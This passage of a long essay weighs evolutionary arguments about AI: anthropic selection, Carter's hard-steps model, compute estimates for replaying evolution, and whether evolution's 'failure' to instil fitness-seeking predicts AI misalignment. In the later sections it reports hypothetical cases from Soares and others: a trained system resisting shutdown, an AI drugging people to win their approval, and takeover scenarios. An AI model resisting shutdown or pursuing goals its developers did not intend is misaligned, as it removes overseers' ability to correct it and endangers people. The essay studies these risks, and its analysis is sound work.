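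If the reference class is beings who evolved intelligence, all of them will find that intelligence evolved on their planet, whether it is hard or easy to evolve. Under the Self-Sampling Assumption, this fact therefore favours neither view. The Self-Indication Assumption multiplies the odds of Non-hard Intelligence over Hard Intelligence by 10^1000, because Non-hard Intelligence would produce that many times more observers like us. Even if all our other evidence made Hard Intelligence a trillion trillion times as likely, Non-hard Intelligence would still be 10^976 times as likely overall.

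This result is complicated by the facts that we evolved late in the Earth's history and that we see no aliens. If intelligence evolved quickly almost everywhere, few civilisations would arise as late as ours, and an earlier one might have settled the Earth before we appeared. The Self-Indication Assumption therefore favours theories on which civilisations like ours are common but something stops them from spreading through space. It also greatly raises the probability that we are in a computer simulation, since an advanced civilisation could create huge numbers of simulated people with our experiences. On each of these theories, intelligence is still not extremely hard to evolve.

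If you accept the Self-Indication Assumption, the evolutionary argument is well supported. But the assumption leads to this conclusion with almost no evidence from biology, and it has other consequences that are hard to believe. For example, if you give any probability above zero to the universe containing infinitely many observers like you, the assumption implies that you should be certain it does. In *The Singularity: A Reply*, Chalmers says he is fairly sympathetic to the assumption. People who reject it have to look for evidence in the history of life.

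### Octopuses, crows and elephants

The selection effect guarantees that intelligence, and whatever it required, evolved at least once among our own ancestors, but not that anything similar evolved on other branches of the tree of life. Convergent evolution, in which an ability also evolves independently on other branches, is therefore evidence that the ability is not extremely hard to evolve.

The last common ancestor of humans and octopuses, a tiny wormlike animal with a very primitive nervous system, lived at least 560 million years ago. Octopuses nevertheless evolved large nervous systems, and they remember, communicate by sight and use tools. Our last common ancestor with crows and ravens lived about 300 million years ago. A crow named Betty, without training, bent a straight wire into a hook to lift a bucket of food out of a tube. Elephants, whose line separated from ours about 100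 million years ago, use tools, have some sense of number and can recognise themselves in a mirror.

Shulman and Bostrom take these cases as evidence against theories that place the great difficulty between the first simple nervous systems and brains like a crow's, because evolution covered that distance several times. The evidence is relevant to AI because it concerns nervous systems, which AI developers have some reason to study, rather than, say, the chemistry of cells.

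The evidence from animal intelligence that evolved separately is weaker than it first appears. A crow's brain may work in a way that could never be extended to human-level thought, just as a chess program that beats every human can be useless for anything else. The separate lineages also inherited features from common ancestors. Even eyes that evolved independently all use proteins called opsins, which the animals' common ancestor already had. The ancestor of octopuses and humans may likewise have had some obscure feature that made later intelligence possible, and evolving that feature may have taken extraordinary luck. Shulman and Bostrom say that neurons evolved only once. They think it unlikely that neurons have a hidden, extremely difficult design, since models of single neurons predict their behaviour well, but they do not rule it out.

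We also can't use convergence to estimate how hard it is to get from a crow or an elephant to a human, because no other living species has made that step. The lack of a second such species doesn't necessarily mean the step is hard. The first species to develop technology may take over the environment in which a second could have evolved, in which case most civilisations would find themselves alone even if the step were easy.

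### Counting the hard steps

The timing of our arrival is also evidence about how likely intelligence is to evolve. In 1983 the physicist Brandon Carter noticed that intelligence took about as long to evolve on Earth as the planet stays habitable, to within a small factor. The speed of evolution and the lifetime of the Sun appear unrelated, so it would be a coincidence if the two times were typically similar. If intelligence typically evolved much faster, we should expect to find ourselves on a much younger planet. Carter concluded that intelligence typically takes far longer to evolve than a planet stays habitable, and that we are on one of the rare planets where it evolved in time.

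He explained this with hard steps. A hard step is an evolutionary transition whose expected waiting time exceeds the period in which a planet is habitable. Suppose intelligence requires n of them in a fixed order, and each has a small constant chance per year of happening once the previous one is complete. If those chances are λ₁, λ₂ and so on, the probability that all n steps are complete by time t is approximately

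λ₁ × λ₂ × … × λₙ × tⁿ / n!

We can observe only a planet where the steps were completed before the habitable period T ran out. To allow for this, we divide the expression by its own value at T. Everything cancels except

(t/T)ⁿ

This is the chance that a successful planet succeeded by time t. It depends on the number of hard steps but not on how hard they were.

The economist Robin Hanson illustrates the same result with locks. Someone has one hour to pick five locks by trial and error, and you hear about the attempt only if it succeeds. One lock may normally take an hour and another a million years. In successful attempts, each of these two locks will have taken about 12 to 18 minutes on average, so you cannot tell from the times which was harder.

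The Earth is about 4.5 billion years old and will probably remain habitable for a little over a billion more, so humans appeared about 80 per cent of the way through that period. With seven hard steps, the chance of appearing this early is 0.8⁷, or about 21 per cent. With four steps it is 41 per cent, with 20 it is about 1 per cent, and with 100 it is two in ten billion. The timing is compatible with seven hard steps but not with hundreds. It also counts against intelligence being very easy to evolve, because it would then probably have arisen earlier.

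Carter first proposed only one or two hard steps because he assumed the Earth would stay habitable for as long as the Sun burned steadily, about ten billion years. He raised the number when he used a shorter estimate of the habitable period, as the title of *Five or six step scenario for evolution?* (2007) indicates. Snyder-Beattie and Bonsall's *Catastrophe risk can accelerate unlikely evolutionary transitions* extends the model to include disasters that can undo a step. Shulman and Bostrom note that if such disasters occur, the original model underestimates the number of hard steps, though probably not by much.

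In Carter's model, hard steps tend to be spread fairly evenly over a planet's history. Shulman and Bostrom infer that at most one is likely to have happened in the six million years since the human and chimpanzee lineages split, a period that covers about 0.13 per cent of the Earth's history. This is encouraging for AI developers but not decisive, because a single hard step in that period could still be the one that matters to them.

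### Was the Earth simply not ready?

Carter saw no reason why intelligence should have been greatly delayed if it was easy to evolve. Mills, Macalady and colleagues (2025), in *A reassessment of the “hard-steps” model for the evolution of intelligent life*, reply that there are several possible geological reasons. Animals need oxygen, and for about the first half of the Earth's history the air had almost none. Judging by the highest permanent human settlements, people need at least 53 to 59 per cent of the present level. The atmosphere has reliably contained that much only for the last 400 million years or so, about 9 per cent of the planet's history. On this view, each major transition happened reasonably soon after conditions allowed it.

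Mills and colleagues consider five evolutionary transitions that researchers often name as events that seem to have happened only once: the origins of life, oxygen-producing photosynthesis, complex cells, animals and humans. They suggest two reasons a likely transition could look unique. Other lineages may have made the same transition and died out without leaving a trace. Or the first lineage to succeed may have prevented others from following, by taking over their habitat or changing the environment. Photosynthesis, for example, filled the air with oxygen and so destroyed the conditions in which life had begun.

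The amoeba *Paulinella* makes the first suggestion plausible. Biologists long thought that complex cells had only once taken in a photosynthetic bacterium and made it a permanent part of themselves, more than a billion years ago, and that all plants descend from that event. *Paulinella* did something very similar 90 to 140 million years ago, and only three photosynthetic species of it are known. If those species had lived and died out a billion years ago, nobody would know that it had happened twice. Mills and colleagues claim to have a testable alternative to the hard-steps model, not a refutation of it.

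Replying in the blog post *Life Without Hard Steps?*, Hanson grants that each transition might have been waiting for the right conditions. But the gaps between the transitions are roughly equal to one another and to the time the Earth has left. Hard steps predict this pattern, whereas he thinks it would be a remarkable coincidence if the transitions had only been waiting for the right conditions. He also asks why we see no alien civilisations spreading across the sky if planets like ours commonly produce them.

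The spacing argument is weaker than it sounds, because researchers choose the steps partly for their spacing. In *The hard steps model and whole Earth-system transitions*, Watson (2025) requires candidate steps to be well spaced, and so rejects a cluster of very early transitions. The question about aliens is harder to answer. Mills and colleagues point out that astronomers have searched only a tiny part of the sky for signals, but a civilisation that had spread across the galaxy might be hard to miss.

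Watson keeps the hard-steps model and builds the geological delays into it. In the original model, the last of n steps happens on average at time nT/(n + 1), so an arrival at 80 per cent of the habitable period fits four steps best. If the planet also spends a total time D in delays, when the next step cannot yet happen, the average becomes

(nT + D) / (n + 1)

Watson takes T as 5.7 billion years and D as 1.5 billion. Setting the average equal to 80 per cent of T gives n = 2.7, so the best fit is two or three steps. His candidates for these steps are oxygen-releasing photosynthesis, complex cells and the origin of humans.

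Astronomers may be able to decide between the two views. If there are no hard steps, oxygen should be common in the atmospheres of older Earth-like planets that have life. Watson predicts that astronomers will almost certainly not find such atmospheres. They would have to detect a gas such as methane alongside the oxygen, because oxygen can also form without life.

Much of this dispute does not matter for AI, because training a neural network does not require photosynthesis to evolve or oxygen to build up in the air. The disputed step that does matter is the origin of humans. Watson counts it as unlikely because he sees no basic reason why a technological species could not have appeared at any time in the last 500 million years. A lack of oxygen explains little of that delay, since by Mills and colleagues' own figures the air has had enough for humans for about 400 million years. They suggest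 instead that human-like intelligence may have evolved more than once among our close relatives, and that our species may have driven the others, such as the Neanderthals, to extinction. If so, evolving human-like intelligence was probably not a hard step, at least for apes.

### What would it cost to replay evolution?

If evolution did not need extraordinary luck, the argument from evolutionary algorithms depends on how much computing it would take to repeat evolution. Shulman and Bostrom estimate this by counting neurons. There are about 10^19 insects. If each had as many neurons as a fruit fly, about 10^5, they would have 10^24 neurons in total. Shulman and Bostrom multiply by ten to cover all other animals, which gives 10^25. Humans before agriculture contributed less than a ten-millionth of that.

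They then imagine using one year of computing to simulate 10^25 neurons through a billion years of evolution, which is longer than nervous systems have existed. The computing speed this requires depends on how much detail each neuron needs. Computer scientists measure that speed in FLOPS, the number of arithmetic operations a machine performs per second.

| Model of a neuron | Operations per second of simulated time | FLOPS needed | Operations over the whole year |
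|---|---|---|---|
| Groups of neurons treated as one unit | 1 to 10 | 10^34 to 10^35 | 3 × 10^41 to 3 × 10^42 |
| Very simple single neuron | 1,000 | 10^37 | 3 × 10^44 |
| Realistic electrical behaviour | 1.2 million | 10^40 | 4 × 10^47 |
| Many separate parts in each neuron | 10^9 to 10^10 | 10^43 to 10^44 | 3 × 10^50 to 3 × 10^51 |

Shulman and Bostrom give the range as 10^31 to 10^44 FLOPS. The upper figure is right, but their own inputs give about 10^34 at the lower end: 10^25 neurons, times 10^9 for the speed, times one operation per second. The fastest supercomputer of the time managed 10^16 FLOPS, and ordinary computers were becoming ten times faster every 6.7 years. They say that even a century of such progress would not be enough. A century would multiply that speed by about 10^15, which would just about reach 10^31, but reaching 10^34 would take roughly 120 years. The corrected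 figure therefore supports their conclusion better than the printed one.

The estimate leaves out the computation needed to simulate bodies and surroundings. If a simulated world had to be accurate to the molecule, running it would take far too much computation to be feasible. But Shulman and Bostrom think a simpler world, designed to reward reasoning, would probably work better than a copy of nature.

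A developer could also avoid much of nature's waste. Selection did not favour intelligence alone. A better brain uses more energy and takes longer to mature, and it is of little use to an animal that will probably be eaten young. Much selection was driven by immune systems and parasites evolving against each other, and the same lethal mutations kept recurring. Shulman and Bostrom say that avoiding such waste might reduce the computation needed by a factor of 10^5, 10^10 or 10^25, and that they have no good way to tell which. Starting from 10^34 FLOPS, the smallest saving leaves 10^29 FLOPS, ten trillion times what that supercomputer can do, while the largest leaves 10^9 FLOPS, which a phone can exceed. This estimate is too uncertain to show whether replaying evolution will soon be feasible.

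Chalmers says in his reply that artificial evolution would not have to reproduce the whole history of life, only some process that also leads to intelligence. He is probably right, but then we can't use that history to estimate the resources such a process would need.

Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, nevertheless used an estimate of evolution's total computation as one of several reference points in a 2020 report on when transformative AI might arrive. This estimate, her "evolution anchor", was about 10^41 operations, near the bottom of the corrected range in the table. The research organisation Epoch AI estimates that xAI used about 5 × 10^26 operations to train Grok 4 in 2025, among the largest published estimates for any model. Cotra's figure is about 200 trillion times larger.

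Yudkowsky objected to this approach in 2021. He argued that evolution, brains and AI programs use computation so differently that the amount one of them used is a very poor guide to how much another will need, just as a brain's power consumption is a poor guide to a data centre's electricity bill. He pointed out that Moravec had estimated the brain's computing power in 1988 and projected human-level AI for around 2010. In Yudkowsky's view, the amount of computing required falls as developers learn more.

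This is a strong objection to using the anchor as a forecast, but a weaker one to using it as an upper limit, since a method that needs less computation would only bring AI sooner. The upper limit is also uncertain, however, because of the observation selection effect. The limit is based on the neurons of one planet where evolution succeeded. If evolution fails on nearly all planets, a developer who replayed it once would almost certainly fail too, and would have to run the whole simulation many times.

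### What trained models leave for the argument to do

By 2026, the most capable models could write substantial software, solve difficult mathematical problems and converse about almost any subject. Developers had trained them with gradient descent on large networks, without replaying evolution or simulating a brain. In his reply to critics, Chalmers had relied mainly on the prospect of simulating a brain in detail, and had given the evolutionary argument only a secondary role.

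These models are better evidence than evolution about what engineers can build, partly because they are more direct. We would have been here to observe AI research whether it succeeded or failed, so its successes aren't subject to the selection effect that weakens the inference from our own origin. The models also provide independent evidence about the skill of engineers, which Shulman and Bostrom found missing from the argument from problem difficulty.

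One objection is that language models learn from text written by people, whose brains evolved, so developers could start from some of evolution's results instead of repeating its search. On this view, the 5 × 10^26 operations do not measure the computation needed to produce intelligence from nothing, and the evolutionary estimates may still be relevant to that question. This is a fair point about computation, but the models' abilities are no less real, and developers who want to build more capable systems will still have human text to use.

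The evolutionary argument is therefore mostly unnecessary for abilities that models already have. It still matters for those they lack or have only unreliably, such as learning a new job over months as a person does. Human brains show that a physical system weighing about a kilogram and a half can do these things, so nobody can reasonably say that physics forbids them. Moravec's comparison with flight supports that conclusion, but it doesn't help predict when machines will have these abilities, since birds had been flying for more than 100 million years before the first aeroplane.

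## Did evolution fail to give humans its own goal?

People also use human evolution to argue that an AI system may end up wanting something its developers never intended. The argument has five steps:

1. Natural selection favoured our ancestors' genes by one measure, inclusive genetic fitness.
2. The people who resulted mostly want other things, such as good food, sex, friendship and status.
3. For most of our history, pursuing those things also served fitness. Once people had contraceptives and artificial sweeteners, it often did not.
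4. So a process that selects hard for one result can produce a mind that pursues another, and the difference may not show until the mind gains new powers or its surroundings change.
5. Developers also train AI systems by selecting for a result. An AI trained to do X may therefore not want X, even if it did X throughout its training.

This shows only that such a mismatch can happen. Some writers argue that it probably will happen and that the result would be disastrous, but a single case is weak evidence for either claim.

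### From taste buds to superintelligence

The biological part of the argument is in Yudkowsky's 2007 essay *Adaptation-Executers, Not Fitness-Maximizers*, which doesn't mention AI. The title comes from the evolutionary psychologists John Tooby and Leda Cosmides. Biologists had often modelled animals as if they were trying to maximise their fitness, because this helped to predict how they forage or choose mates. Tooby and Cosmides rejected this model as a description of how animals make decisions. They point out, in a passage quoted in the LessWrong Wiki's *Adaptation executors*, that natural selection cannot "see" an individual in a particular situation and tailor its behaviour to fit. An animal has only the drives that worked for its ancestors.

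Yudkowsky separates the cause of a trait from its consequences. The taste for sugar spread because it helped our ancestors, but today it may lead someone to eat too much chocolate, gain weight, get fewer dates and have fewer children. A taste bud contains no record of why it spread, so it keeps working the same way when the reason no longer applies. Similarly, a screwdriver does not reshape itself to fit a different screw, even though its designer meant it to turn screws.

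In *Risks from Learned Optimization* (2019), Hubinger and colleagues applied this idea to machine learning. They warn that if training produces a system that itself searches for ways to reach a goal, the safety properties of the training objective may not carry over to that system. Researchers had been calling such systems "optimization daemons", a name that came out of discussions about humans and evolution. Hubinger and colleagues say in a footnote that they dropped the name partly because it makes the systems sound human.

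Soares, in *A central AI alignment problem* (2022), predicted when the mismatch would appear. He expects that at some point an AI's abilities will begin to work well far outside the situations it was trained in, while its good behaviour will not. He calls this the sharp left turn. Our ancestors ate because they were hungry and had sex because it felt good, and they could not have reasoned about genetic fitness. Modern humans can, but they did not start eating and having sex for the sake of fitness, and they invented condoms. Humans also reached the moon without first going through generations of selection for skill at rocket engineering.

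Soares thinks abilities carry over better than goals because the same lessons about accurate thinking are useful for almost any task. Many kinds of training therefore teach those lessons, but nothing similar leads a system to adopt the goals its developers prefer. He imagines a company called OpenMind that trains its systems in video games. The systems learn to pursue goals described in English, to let certain characters remove them from the game, and to answer moral questions correctly. Then one system becomes far more capable and starts to resist being shut down, because a shutdown would stop it from getting what it wants.

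On this view, good behaviour before the turn is poor evidence of good behaviour after it. Soares admits this is inconvenient, because sceptics may not see convincing evidence until it is too late. He says a technical understanding of how intelligence works could change his mind.

Human evolution supports only part of this prediction. People became far more capable while keeping many of their old tastes. But nothing in our ancestors' history resembles the training OpenMind gave its systems to accept being switched off, so we cannot learn from evolution whether such training would last. A commenter asked Soares whether raising a child counts as another example of developing an intelligence. Raising a child is more like that training, and many children keep much of what their parents taught them.

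Yudkowsky and Soares made the case to a general audience in their 2025 book. According to AI Frontiers' *Summary of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”* (2025), the book stresses how hard the outcome is to foresee. Someone who knew only the rules of natural selection could hardly have predicted peacocks' tails or sucralose, a calorie-free sweetener. An AI trained to win people's approval might drug them to make them express approval, or want something as far from human flourishing as sucralose is from sugar. On the podcast Clearer Thinking, Soares said that a small difference between what our ancestors pursued and what was good for them became large as technology improved.

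Hubinger and colleagues warned that safety properties may not carry over. Yudkowsky and Soares now draw a much stronger conclusion, that training will almost certainly fail to produce drives that stay compatible with human well-being, although the evidence about humans has hardly changed.

### Do people still have children when they can choose?

The United Nations' *World Population Prospects 2024* puts the world's fertility rate at about 2.3 children per woman, down from about five in the 1960s. A population with low child mortality needs about 2.1 to keep its size without immigration, and more than half of all countries are now below that. In South Korea the rate was about 0.75 in 2024. If it stayed there, 100 South Koreans would have about 36 children and 13 grandchildren. The world's population is still growing, and the UN expects it to peak in the 2080s at a little over ten billion.

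Demographers disagree about how much each cause contributes to falling birth rates, but they usually cite better survival of children, more schooling and paid work for women, the cost of raising a family in a city, and contraception. Modern contraceptives cannot be the whole explanation, because French birth rates began to fall in the eighteenth century. The number of children people want also changes. *Soap Operas and Fertility* (La Ferrara, Chong and Duryea, 2012) found that birth rates in Brazil fell in places that began to receive a television network whose soap opera heroines mostly had one child or none. In a 2025 survey of 14 countries for the United Nations Population Fund, 39 per cent of people said that financial limitations had affected, or would affect, their ability to have the family they wanted.

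Some of this decline does not reduce fitness. Parents who have three children, all of whom survive, do as well as parents who have six and lose three. Having fewer children could even increase fitness if those children did so well that they left more descendants. Goodman, Koupil and Lawson (2012) tested this in *Low fertility increases descendant socioeconomic position but reduces long-term fitness*, using records of about 14,000 Swedes born in the early twentieth century and of their descendants. The descendants of people with small families were better off, but there were fewer of them. So in at least one rich country, people were having fewer children than was best for their fitness.

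Contraception shows that people can want sex without wanting a child from it, but not that they don't want children. A couple may use contraceptives for ten years and then have the two children they always planned. Spacing births can also be good for the children they already have.

Sperm donation is better evidence of what people are trying to do. In *A lot of people want kids*, a page on their book's website, Yudkowsky and Soares point out that sperm banks pay donors. If men generally wanted as many genetic descendants as possible, donors would pay the banks. Men miss out on fewer descendants than it seems, since clinics reject many applicants and often limit how many families can use one donor. And because no ancestor could have had a child this way, men's lack of interest is weak evidence about how well their drives worked in the past.

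A few people do go to great lengths to have biological children. Jacob Cannell thinks human evolution is an example of successful alignment. In *Are humans misaligned with evolution?*, he mentions men who donate sperm for little or no pay, and some who commit crimes to do it. His opponent agrees that such people exist but thinks they are very rare. Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that even these people care about genes as such. Some may only want to beat other men, and might compete just as hard over children who had no DNA.

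People who adopt an unrelated child spend years raising someone who shares no more of their genes than a stranger does. An infertile person whose only aim was to spread their genes would help nieces and nephews instead. Adoption therefore shows that parental love does not depend on shared genes. But many adoptive parents first tried to conceive, and couples often go through repeated fertility treatment to have a child biologically related to at least one of them. A genetic connection, or the experience of pregnancy, evidently matters to many people.

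Yudkowsky and Soares separate love of children from concern for genes by imagining a treatment that replaces all the DNA in a child's cells with other molecular machinery. The child becomes immune to every disease and is otherwise unchanged. They expect most parents would eventually be delighted to have it. Their guess is plausible, though nobody has faced this choice.

### Will selection bring the birth rate back up?

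Bostrom and colleagues think selection could eventually favour people who want many children, in which case the fall in fertility may correct itself. Suppose 1 per cent of a population belongs to a group whose women have four children each, while other women have 1.5, and children always stay in their parents' group. Outsiders outnumber the group by 99 to 1 at first. Each generation multiplies that ratio by 1.5/4, or 0.375, so after five generations the group is in the majority.

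The result is very different if half of the group's children leave and adopt the outsiders' habits. Four children per woman is two per person, so one stays and one leaves, and the group keeps a constant size. Outsiders have 0.75 children per person and also gain the leavers. If r is the number of outsiders per group member, then in each generation

new r = 0.75r + 1

which settles at r = 4. The group never grows beyond 20 per cent of the population. These numbers are invented, but they show that selection may do little to restore the birth rate if children often abandon their parents' way of life. Reliable contraception has been widely available for only two or three generations, so it is too early to tell which case is closer to the truth.

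### Was fitness ever the target?

The most basic objection is that fitness was never selection's target, so humans cannot have missed it. Kaj Sotala made this case in a 2023 post, which *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse* (2025), a review of the debate, lists among the works it responds to. He holds that selection favours particular traits, which change with the circumstances, and that fitness is a measure of how strongly it favours them. Some bacteria, for example, make both a toxin and its antidote, which gives them an advantage while their neighbours have no antidote. Once all the survivors have one, making the toxin wastes energy, and selection favours bacteria that stop.

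Steven Kimbrough's 1980 article *Concepts of fitness and selection* supports him on the biology. Kimbrough compares four major definitions of fitness and argues that under all four, fitness measures the intensity of selection. He says this explains why biologists can state the basic theory of evolution without mentioning fitness.

A critical comment on Sotala's post accepts most of these facts but argues that the analogy still holds. If a forest gets darker, selection may switch from favouring light moths to favouring dark ones. In both cases the favoured moths are the ones that survive and reproduce better, so it is reasonable to describe selection as favouring survival and reproduction. Similarly, when a program learns Go by playing against copies of itself, a tactic that wins early in training may lose later, once its opponents have learned to counter it, but the program is still trained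 to win.

More importantly, the critic says the argument holds even if evolution had no target. It requires only that drives which had a certain effect in the old environment persist when they no longer have it. The effect can change a great deal when the drive is abstract. Breathing is nearly the same action everywhere, but curiosity and the fear of death leave people to work out what to do. For most of history nobody could eradicate a disease. Then people with the same drives developed vaccines, set up international organisations and wiped out smallpox.

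Sotala replies by accepting a weak version of the argument, that an AI's behaviour may drift by some unknown amount when its circumstances change, but he rejects the strong version, that the human record shows it will drift catastrophically far. He thinks that people who lived thousands of years ago would have understood why we eradicated smallpox, even if they wondered why we shared the cure with other tribes. We can still follow the motives of characters in Homer and *Gilgamesh*. He suggests that we would generally be happy with the result if an AI's drives carried over to new situations as recognisably as ours did.

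Sotala is right that the human record does not establish the strong version, but his comparison between ancient and modern people does not quite address what matters for AI. Both groups have the same basic drives, so it is unsurprising that they understand one another. Developers need to know whether an AI's drives match what they intended. If they do not, it would not be reassuring for the AI to remain recognisably the same as it became more powerful.

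Cannell's opponent in the dialogue proposes separate names for the two situations. "Selection-misalignment" is when a process, which need not have goals of its own, selects for one thing and produces an agent that pursues another. An agent is "values-misaligned" when it tramples on the goals of another agent that made it. Humans can only be selection-misaligned with natural selection, but an AI could be both selection-misaligned with its training process and values-misaligned with its developers. Sotala's objection therefore changes how we should describe the human case, but the lesson for AI remains.

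### Is a species of eight billion a success?

*Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)* (Cannell, 2023) makes nearly the opposite objection. It measures success by the number of copies of human genes and finds that humans have done extremely well. Cannell estimates that we have outdone a typical great ape species by a factor of more than 10,000. Compared with chimpanzees, the factor is about 40,000, since there are about eight billion humans and perhaps 200,000 chimpanzees. He compares Soares to an engineer who criticises one component of a machine while ignoring how well the whole machine performs. A brain that runs on about 20 watts could not calculate the effect of every action on its genes, so a set of rough drives was the better design.

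Cannell also says that if evolution had failed, with intelligence usually leading species to stop reproducing, we should find traces of intelligent dinosaurs or the ruins of elephant cities, left by species that died out soon after they developed technology. We find none, but the more likely explanation is that no other species ever reached that stage. We have only one example of a technological species, and it has had reliable contraception for less than a century.

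His critics reply that he is using the wrong measure of success. Selection within a species favours genes that become more common relative to their alternatives, and this can happen while the species shrinks. In a hypothetical population, each person normally leaves one surviving child. Gene A makes its carriers leave 10 per cent more children than non-carriers, but it also causes pollution that reduces everyone's reproduction by 30 per cent once everyone has the gene. Carriers do better than non-carriers at every stage, so the gene spreads to the whole population. Each person then leaves 0.7 × 1.1 = 0.77 children, and after ten generations only about 7 per cent of the population remains.

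Cannell answers that selection also acts between groups and between species, so genes that ruin their hosts tend to disappear eventually. That does happen, but his opponent argues that most of the selection that shaped humans was among individuals of the same species. If so, the size of the human population does not measure what selection favoured in our ancestors. Cannell replies that this makes no difference, because humans have not failed by any reasonable measure.

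### What would each standard mean for AI?

Much of this disagreement is about how to define success. If success means deliberately trying to spread our genes, nearly all of us fail. That shows that selecting for a result need not produce a mind that aims for it. But this is not alarming in itself. A mother who feeds her baby out of love serves her fitness as well as one who does it to spread her genes, and an AI could be reliably helpful without having helpfulness as an explicit goal.

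Judged by whether human behaviour serves fitness, evolution has had mixed success. Human drives served fitness well enough for hundreds of thousands of years but now do so less well in rich countries, as the Swedish records show. For AI, this supports Sotala's weak version and suggests developers should retest a system whenever it gains new capabilities or is used in a new setting. They would have to study AI systems to learn how far its behaviour would drift.

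If the standard is the number of people alive, humans have succeeded so far. Cannell thinks we should expect something like this from AI, with systems whose goals differ somewhat from ours but which still greatly increase what we value. He makes an exception for a single AI that quickly takes over the world. He compares this to one medieval person gaining magical power over everything, and gives only a 50 to 90 per cent chance that the resulting world would still score well on genetic fitness. He expects many AI systems instead, and argues that their different errors would average out. That works only if the errors are independent. Nearly everyone likes sweet food, so a larger population would still like sucralose, and AI systems trained in similar ways may share their errors too.

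Soares accepts that many people care about having children and love them very much, but he does not find this reassuring, because people regularly give up fitness for other things. Few would give up their enjoyment of beautiful scenery for a more efficient way of finding safe places to live, and fewer still would agree to die and be replaced by something that used their atoms to spread their genes. If an AI cared about goodness only as we care about fitness, he argues, it would find its own equivalents of contraception and the future would not be very good. Pursuing either of two goals usually leads to similar actions when the goals overlap, but can lead to very different ones when someone is powerful enough to pursue either goal to an extreme.

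Carlsmith, in *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, accepts that conclusion for an AI that pursues long-term goals of its own as hard as it can, but he denies that developers have to build one. They could aim for systems that follow instructions and refuse to deceive people or seize power, and he thinks such systems can be safe even if their motives are imperfect and rather strange. He points out that image classifiers make some mistakes no person would make, yet are reliable enough to use. He still thinks that relying on smarter-than-human AI systems with strange motives is extremely dangerous. The seriousness of a loose match between goals therefore depends on what kind of system developers build, which cannot be inferred from human evolution.

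Our large population may also be a poor model for how AI would treat us. People developed farming and medicine mainly because they wanted to eat and stay alive. This multiplied human genes because, so far, every human body contains them. The treatment Yudkowsky and Soares imagine would remove that connection, and parents would probably accept it. Today's AI systems depend on people to run power stations and make chips, so an AI with its own goals would have some reason to keep us alive and working. Once machines could do those jobs, that reason would disappear, and our safety would depend on whether the AI cared about us.

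## Is training an AI enough like natural selection?

Human evolution shows that a process can select for one result and produce minds that pursue others. Whether that is a reason to expect the same of AI depends on how closely training resembles selection. Critics of the analogy point out that the two processes change different things and pass on very different amounts of information. They add that a language model has human concepts our ancestors lacked, and that developers can supervise it. Most of these differences are real, but some are less reassuring than critics suggest.

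### Changing a mind or changing its recipe

Natural selection changes a genome that sets up a learning brain, whereas gradient descent changes the learner itself. Steven Byrnes bases his argument in *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI* on this difference. He says that people who forecast AI from evolution assume three things together. First, developers will run an automated search, the outer algorithm, which finds another algorithm, the inner one. Second, the search will do the real design work, so developers will not know how the inner algorithm works, or even that it contains, say, a planning process. Third, the inner algorithm will be intelligent on its own, just as a person can answer a hard question without further evolution. Byrnes can imagine any two of these being true of advanced AI, but he does not expect all three.

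His main reason is that automated search suits some algorithms much better than others. It works well for an image classifier, which takes little compute to run and has to capture a great many details about the shapes and colours of trucks. It is much less suited to a learning algorithm, which can occupy a supercomputer for weeks and relies on a few simple principles, such as that something seen before will probably appear again. People therefore write learning algorithms themselves, and Byrnes knew of no leading one that a search had designed from scratch. He compares this to flight, where engineers studied birds and aerodynamics instead of breeding aircraft from random designs.

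He therefore prefers to match training to within-lifetime learning, with engineers in the place of evolution.

Language models do not fit either scheme neatly. In 2021, when GPT-3 was the best-known model, Byrnes doubted that such a model could be generally intelligent without further learning. He compares a human mind that stopped updating itself to an amnesiac. Most models' weights are still fixed during use, yet the models can reason at length and pick up a new task from a few examples in a prompt. People wrote the learning algorithm, as he expected, but gradient descent produced the reasoning, which developers only partly understand. These models therefore come closer to meeting all three of his conditions than he predicted, although people disagree about whether to call them AGI.

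Buckman's *Gradient Descent Is Not Learning, But Evolution* reverses Byrnes's match, comparing gradient descent to evolution and reserving the word "learning" for what a trained model does with its prompt. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy made a similar comparison on Dwarkesh Patel's podcast in October 2025, when he called pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text, "crappy evolution". He argued that evolution must have built a great deal into a newborn zebra, since it runs within minutes, and that pretraining gives a network a comparable starting point by imitating what people have written. A few weeks earlier, on the same podcast, Richard Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, had rejected imitation as a starting point. He argued that animals learn by acting and seeing what happens, without anyone showing them the correct output. Both men think today's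 language models are unlike animals, but only Karpathy thinks pretraining is a useful substitute for evolution.

### Why did human abilities grow so fast?

Quintin Pope uses the difference in level to argue against Soares's sharp left turn, the prediction that an AI's abilities will suddenly outgrow its good behaviour. *Does human evolution imply a sharp left turn from AIs?* (2023) begins with an ordinary animal species, in which what each generation learns is lost when it dies. Only the genome carries over, slightly changed by selection. Humans also pass on some of their learning through culture.

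That exception matters because brains learn much faster than genomes change. If a brain makes two updates per second, then over a 20-year generation it makes

2 × 31.5 million seconds × 20 ≈ 1.2 billion updates

while selection makes one. Suppose that only one part in 10,000 of what people learn reaches later generations. Culture would still accumulate knowledge about 100,000 times as fast as the genome does. On this account, human brains improved gradually, and the sudden change came when learning could build up from one generation to the next.

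The calculation treats one change to a brain as equal to one change to a species' genome. Pope thinks changes to a brain probably count for more, but nobody has measured this, and the one in 10,000 figure is his guess. Even if the result were 100 times too high, culture would still be 1,000 times faster than selection, which is enough for his argument.

AI developers spend most of their computing power on a single large training run, rather than training a system for a billion steps, deleting it, and then adjusting its design by one step. OpenAI predicted some aspects of GPT-4's performance from models trained with 1,000 to 10,000 times less computation, so it did not need to repeat the full run many times. Researchers have also experimented with putting one training loop inside another. An early method used 10 to 40 times more computation in its inner loop, and later work removed almost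 all of that computation with about the same performance.

New models start from scratch and must relearn what earlier models learned, as each human generation would without culture. Reusing past training would save little computation, though, because each leading model uses far more than the one before. If each uses ten times as much, all the earlier models together used 1/10 + 1/100 + 1/1,000 and so on, or about 11 per cent of what the newest one needs, and even perfect reuse would save no more than that.

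Pope concludes that a developer could repeat the human leap only by building a learner whose reward takes no account of human aims, giving it about a billion times more optimisation than the process that designed it, and then letting it run without supervision. He compares this to making cars with landmines for hubcaps, where other manufacturers would learn nothing about their own cars from the explosions.

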